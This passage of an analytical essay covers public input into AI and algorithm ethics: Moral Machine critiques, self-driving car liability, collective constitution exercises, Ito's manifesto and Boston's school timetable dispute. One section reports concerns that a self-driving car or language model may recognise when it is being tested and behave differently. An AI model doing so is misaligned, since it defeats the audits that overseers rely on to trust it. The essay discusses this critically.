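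Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected to how Bigman and Gray had worded the options. Two of them mentioned killing people, while the option to treat people equally did not, which made it sound nicer. When Bigman and Gray tried wording that made equality sound less appealing, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. The reply also drew on 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. The strong preferences, including the one for saving the young, held up in this data, but the preference for high-status characters did not. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have picked up a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

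The sliders also had a problem, since each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. The two methods gave conflicting results on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users leaned towards the young. Germany's official ethics commission had said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Someone could find public support for or against that rule by choosing which questionnaire to use.

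In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) raises the more basic objection that public agreement gives nobody a moral licence to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. The Moral Machine team had not quite said that it does. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) write that policy experts should settle ethical trade-offs, rather than leaving them to a referendum. They want the experts to know what the public thinks, so that the experts can either follow public opinion or prepare to explain why they haven't.

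This is a sensible answer to Harris, but it gives up much of what Ito asked for. Ito wanted the public to be "the ultimate creator and controller" of the machine, but this answer makes the public a group that experts consult. It also doesn't cover the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, in which the average of the votes would determine who dies when the law doesn't settle the question. Rahwan and two others who defended leaving trade-offs to experts had also helped design that system.

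Another common complaint is that such accidents almost never happen. Awad and colleagues reply that small versions of the same choice come up all the time, for example in how much room a car leaves a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. In their hypothetical example, ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but the second leaves cyclists hardly any safer. The need to decide how to distribute risk is probably the best reason to ask the public about cars at all. The Moral Machine doesn't cover this, because every death in its dilemmas is certain, and the team says that its data provide only a starting point.

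### Who answers for a crash

Ito asked whether people who felt they had enough say in how a self-driving car behaves might also feel that they, or their government, were responsible for the damage it causes. That could relieve carmakers of a product liability problem that every company in the field would face.

Even if the public feels responsible, there are good reasons to make the company pay for crashes. Rahwan notes that a person who will bear the consequences of a machine's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Someone who contributed one click in 40 million has almost no such reason, and couldn't fix the car anyway. Many crashes would also have nothing to do with the public's views on whom to save, such as those in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

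Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, keeps responsibility with companies. Each type of self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to regulators for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A 2018 Act requires the insurer to compensate victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, and allows it to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

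The 2024 Act gives the public some input. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles for judging the cars, after consulting groups that represent road users. But this does not make the public or the government liable for a crash. A government could choose to compensate victims, as several do for vaccine injuries, but that would be an ordinary decision about public spending and would not depend on the public having trained the car.

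### Asking the public about chatbots

Companies have since asked the public how language models, the systems behind chatbots, should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

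Anthropic reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that a model trained on a constitution written with public input did about as well on maths and general knowledge as one trained on the company's own, and showed less social bias. This is the closest anyone has come to Ito's proposal, because the public's own words were used in training. But Anthropic's staff decided which statements to merge or leave out, and the model remained an experiment. The company later used one principle from the exercise, on disability, in its Claude 3 models.

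OpenAI's more recent work involves people from more countries but gives them a less direct role in training. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. They didn't comment directly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

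OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Where the gaps were largest, a researcher or a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI reviewed these internally, also considering safety policy and practical limits, and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

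The 80% figure deserves some caution. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's. The company acknowledges these limits, and also that it did not go back to the participants to check that the final proposals were what they meant.

It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. This avoids the problem of the 100 voters, but Rahwan added a social contract because people disagree. OpenAI says that collective alignment and similar feedback help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That seems overstated, because the company wrote the survey questions and decided what to do with the answers.

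### Machines that recognise a test

Rahwan warned that the audits he and Ito wanted might fail as car emissions tests had. Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with "defeat devices", software that recognised an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then relaxed them on the road. Rahwan thought a self-driving car might detect a simulated test from its unusually high number of ethical dilemmas, and then drive differently.

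Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described more signs than before that the model recognised that it was being evaluated. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves worse outside it, but it makes a good score harder to trust.

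One of the public tests Ito suggested was asking a machine questions. This now looks like a weaker method than watching what the machine does, especially if the questions are as unusual as whether to kill a doctor or a dog. Regulators can count how many passengers, pedestrians and cyclists a company's cars injure per million miles, and a program that shifted risk onto cyclists would eventually show up in those figures. Chatbots are harder to watch because their conversations are mostly private and the companies that run them hold the records.

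## The 2017 manifesto and the Boston school timetable

In their October 2016 Wired conversation, Ito asked Barack Obama how to build societal values into AI. They also discussed extended intelligence, the term Ito prefers to artificial intelligence. It then meant little more than a useful tool, which MIT News described as machine learning that augments human capabilities. Over the next year Ito gave the term a much wider meaning in a manifesto, where he moved some way from the question he had asked Obama.

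### The argument of "Resisting Reduction"

The manifesto, *Resisting Reduction* (Ito, 2017), grew partly out of a discussion of *The Human Use of Human Beings* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Ito posted a draft in October 2017, and by December he had published version 1.0 and was asking readers for revisions, as Boing Boing's *Emergence emergency* (2017) reported.

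Ito begins with biology, where living things trade in many "currencies", such as oxygen and glucose, and no single one can be exchanged for all the others. Organisms evolve to use what others give off, and feedback keeps the system in balance. Modern societies, he argues, mostly pursue money and power. He compares companies that grow regardless of their surroundings to cancers.

Ito mainly criticizes belief in the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve exponentially until it surpasses humans. He calls this belief a religion and thinks it simply applies an older worship of economic growth to computers. In Silicon Valley, financial success strengthens the belief, which leads to more of the same investment in a positive feedback loop. He sees very little negative feedback, the kind that makes a thermostat turn off the heating once a room is warm enough.

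He also points out that most growth in nature follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, and that the start of an S-curve looks exponential. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and follows the standard S-curve formula towards a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are almost the same, at 32 and 31. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and about 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. This is a fair warning against extending a trend for ever, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, and AI could level off far above human ability.

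Ito's alternative starts from the idea that designers are part of the system they design. Early cyberneticists assumed that a scientist could observe a system from outside and an engineer could then control it. Later work treated the observer as part of the system, and Ito quotes Kevin Slavin's line "You're Not Stuck In Traffic--You Are Traffic." On this view, people who build AI are changing a society they belong to and cannot fully understand. The phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests a machine separate from people, so Ito uses "extended intelligence" for the whole system of humans and machines. He calls his approach "participant design" and sums up its attitude as "Humility over Control".

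To decide where to intervene, Ito draws on Donella Meadows, a systems theorist who ranked the ways of changing a complex system. In her ranking, adjusting a system's numbers, or even its rules, does less than changing its goals or its paradigm, the shared beliefs behind those goals. In a bail court, for instance, the cut-off score is a number, and whether a judge may overrule it is a rule. Moving from predicting who will miss court to helping people get there would change the goal. Ito wants change at the deepest level and expects it to come through culture. He cites Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish politician who said in 1707 that he would rather write a nation's songs than its laws, and he puts his hope in the music and art of young people.

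### A development or a retreat?

Version 1.0 of the manifesto mentions neither society in the loop nor Rahwan, so it can hardly be called the next version of the 2016 proposal. Ito connected the two himself a few months later, in an April 2018 article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He reused the essay's passage on how engineers train machines, returned to lensing and the Moral Machine, and described extended intelligence as "the principle of bringing society or humans into the loop". By writing "society or humans", Ito passed over the distinction on which Rahwan had built his theory, between one person correcting a machine and a society working out what it wants from one.

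The article's best example is a proposal by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Media Lab, to engineer a mouse that would resist Lyme disease. He invited residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts, to govern the project, and gave them the power to end it at any time. His team would be the "technical hands", and might work for a decade or more on something the residents then refused to let them use.

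Ito treats ordinary people as participants in both the essay and the manifesto, but the manifesto conflicts with his 2016 call for the public to control the machine. In 2017 he wrote that designing systems to take part responsibly in larger ones matters more than trying to control them.

The manifesto can be seen as a development of the essay's proposal. In Meadows's terms, a public that trains a bail model is mostly adjusting numbers, and however well it does so, the court will still rely on prediction. Ito was turning against bail prediction at about the same time, and the manifesto gives a general reason to oppose it. It also improves on the essay's picture of a public that steers the machine from outside. People change their habits and expectations in response to a machine, so the values they would teach it next year may partly result from its own influence.

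But the manifesto has no equivalent of the tests, audits and redistribution of power that the essay called for. A song or a new sensibility cannot make a company open its records or give a defendant jailed because of a risk score a way to appeal. Ito hasn't given up on institutions, since he says people should keep working "at every layer of the system", but he thinks the cultural layer has the most potential.

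The charge of retreat is probably the stronger one, because the manifesto recommends humility to everybody. Humility suits an engineer who is about to change other people's lives, but it is much less useful to those people, who already have too little control. Esvelt's arrangement sensibly combined humility for the scientists with control for the islanders.

### What Boston asked the algorithm to do

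In December 2017, while Ito was collecting comments on version 1.0, a dispute began in Boston, across the river from MIT, over an algorithm for setting school start times. The city's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that each bus could serve several of them. According to a Boston.com explainer, *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary students started at or before 8:00, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, and some walked home in the dark. Starting every school at about 8:30 would have made the buses far more expensive.

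The district held an open contest for a better system. Dimitris Bertsimas, an MIT professor, won it with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their program at first only calculated what the buses would cost. This had been so hard to work out that the city could barely consider new start times. The team then extended the program to search for a whole timetable. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that it did in about thirty minutes what had taken staff weeks.

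The team wanted teenagers to start later and young children to finish earlier, gave priority to special education, and tried not to raise the budget. They also aimed for fairness, which Goodman describes as reducing the gap in start times between white and minority students, while Ito writes that the old times were unfair mostly to lower-income families. Superintendent Tommy Chang told parents that the timetable would be more racially balanced "because race was not used as a factor", as GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017) reported. Parents could hardly judge the trade-offs if the aims themselves were unclear.

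The explainer and GBH give the district's figures for the change:

| Share of students | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8:00 | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

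Teenagers would have gained the most. Across all ages, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with only 39% of white students under the old timetable. Among young children, the plan would have closed the racial gap in starts before 8:00, but by giving more children in every group an early start. A Black seven-year-old would have been considerably more likely to start before 8:00 than under the old timetable.

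### What families had been asked

The district had surveyed thousands of parents and staff, whose favourite start times fell between 8:00 and 8:30, and had reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach. Most parents at the meetings supported later starts for high schools. But according to a Boston Education Justice Alliance article in the Bay State Banner, *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, nobody asked them whether they would accept earlier starts for younger children in return. The alliance also complained that parents had no say in what data went into the algorithm. The School Committee voted for the change on 6 December, and the district announced the new times the next day.

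Boston had collected people's wishes but had not asked them to choose between those wishes, as Rahwan's social contract was supposed to do. Families instead received a finished timetable that changed the hours of 84% of schools and moved start times at some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15.

More than 80 people signed up to complain at the next committee meeting. One mother, Susan Lombardi-Verticelli, told the members, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted." Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, asked who would pay for after-school care that she already could not afford. At one YMCA, care for two children cost over $700 a month. An online petition drew nearly 9,000 signatures, and Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, said she would vote against the schools budget if the plan went ahead.

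On 22 December the district shelved the new timetable. Chang wrote to families that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017). Boston kept the team's new bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. Goodman says the city gave up as much as $15 million in further savings, along with later start times for teenagers.

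### How Ito changed his mind

That same day the Boston Globe published *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), an opinion piece by Ito and Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts. They criticised the new timetable but blamed the political process that had set the priorities. In his ACLU article the following April, Ito still sided with the protesters, writing of an AI program "scrapped after outcry from working parents and others".

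Ito gave a different account in a later Wired column, *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. Delarue and Martin had read the opinion piece and written to say, politely, that he didn't have the whole story. When they met, the researchers showed Ito and Crockford a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all were white, though white families make up only about 15% of the school system. Ito now thought that many of the changes had disadvantaged privileged families, and that the city had "caved to the pressure" and thrown away years of work. He compared the parents to the people in Rahwan's car survey, who approve of a car that sacrifices its passenger but wouldn't buy one.

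Ito believed that people would have accepted the plan as better overall if they had understood its purpose. He recommended deliberative polling, in which a statistically representative group of residents spends several days debating what a policy's goals should be. He also praised a simulation that the Globe later published, and wished parents had had it from the start. It let readers change the weight given to cost, parents' preferences and students' health and see the results.

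This second view corrects the first but goes too far. A photograph of a meeting shows who could attend, and the people who objected may have been quite different. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan along with two other groups in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. They calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so even an equal share of bad start times would burden them more. Ito doesn't mention the groups' objection in his column.

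Some of the families expected to benefit were also unhappy. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee had always supported later high-school starts, but their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* passed on worries from teenagers and their parents about after-school jobs, activities and looking after younger siblings. Other families who stood to gain probably paid little attention, as Ito suggests, so the city heard little from them.

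Who counted as "society" in Boston therefore depended heavily on how officials listened. The survey reached thousands of people but didn't show them the trade-off. The protest showed the harm clearly, but mainly the harm to people with the time and confidence to turn up. Deliberative polling would address both faults, and it is the best idea in Ito's column. A minority could still be outvoted, since a representative group might well decide that better sleep for thousands of teenagers was worth a 7:15 start for a few schools. Goodman adds that families needed some way to contest the result. She also notes that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, which would have meant less equity.

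Delarue and Martin later had more success in San Francisco. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025), written with Z. Lian, they describe a faster algorithm that let policymakers explore many timetables before choosing one. The city changed the hours of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saves over $5 million a year. The researchers surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022, after the change. The tool put policymakers in the loop, which seems to have been enough to get a timetable adopted, but it gave parents a smaller role than Ito had wanted for those in Boston.

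### A reply to the manifesto

Ito had invited essays in response to the manifesto, and Sasha Costanza-Chock, then an associate professor at MIT, won the competition with *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*. The essay begins with an airport body scanner. The operator must press a button for male or female, and the machine then flags whatever differs from the statistical norm for that sex. Most passengers never learn this, but Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, sets off the alarm whichever button the operator presses and is then physically searched.

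Costanza-Chock therefore argues that designers should rebuild such systems around the experience of the people those systems harm. They share Ito's dislike of reducing everything to profit, but object that capitalism alone does not explain the damage, because race, gender and class work together. They cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's example of Black women who sued General Motors for discrimination. The court rejected the claim because the company hired white women and the evidence of bias against Black people in general was too weak. An audit that tests an algorithm for sex bias and race bias separately can likewise miss bias against Black women.

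Costanza-Chock sees a close match between Ito's participant design and the principles of the Design Justice Network, which put the people directly affected by a design at the centre of the process. These principles are more specific than the manifesto, whose phrase "we are participants" covers both the engineer and the traveller. They would have improved the consultation in Boston but could not have settled the dispute, because the plan directly affected both teenagers who were short of sleep and small children waiting for a bus at 6:30, and both groups had a good claim to be at the centre.

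MIT Press published a collection of the responses in 2021 as *Against Reduction* (Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2021), with seven essays, an introduction by Kate Darling, and the manifesto as an appendix. A bookseller's listing dated February 2020 gives the title as *Resisting Reduction*, with nine responses and Ito as editor. By then Ito had resigned from MIT, and the 2021 title page does not name him. The publisher describes the 2021 book in gentler terms than the manifesto's, conceding that "We need not always resist reduction", since simplifying helps people understand complicated situations.

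### The manifesto's doubts in 2026

Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, recounts that on 12 September 2026 the leaders of three of the biggest AI companies seemed to agree that it was time to moderate the pace of development. Ito claims that Silicon Valley has very little negative feedback, and these leaders' calls for restraint are at least a beginning of it. But Palfrey takes their words with "a very big grain of salt", given the companies' record and the lack of limits from governments.

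The episode gives less support to the idea that growth slows down and things adapt. If the people running these companies thought they had to slow AI on purpose, it had evidently not levelled off by itself. Growth may still follow an S-curve, but there is no guarantee that it will level off in time.

Ito's website has a smaller example of extended intelligence from the same year. *obsidian-net*, a post under the name of his AI agent, jibot, describes how the agent maintains his collection of about 4,300 notes. The agent also studies systems that other people have published and drafts improvements to its own, which Ito approves or rejects. This arrangement has one human in the loop, and the post does not discuss how a society should govern AI.

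The political theorist Hélène Landemore did take that up in September 2026. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments. The assembly would resemble the deliberative polling that Ito recommended for Boston, but on a vastly larger scale. The manifesto had set aside the 2016 essay's demand for public control in favour of songs, and Landemore's proposal returns to that demand.
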